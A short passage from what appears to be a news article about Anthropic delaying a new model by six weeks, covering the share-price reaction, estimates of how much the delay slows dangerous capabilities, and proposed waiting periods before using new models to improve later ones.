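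Investors didn't seem to expect the delay to cost much. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, to almost $99. One morning of trading isn't enough to separate the effect of the delay from that of other news, and a share price measures only what owners expect to earn, not the effect on patients who might have to wait longer for a cure.

Those patients would probably not wait much longer. Anthropic continues its other research while it holds back the new model, so Lifland expects the six-week delay to set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. The Straits Times attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models and keep up with competitors.
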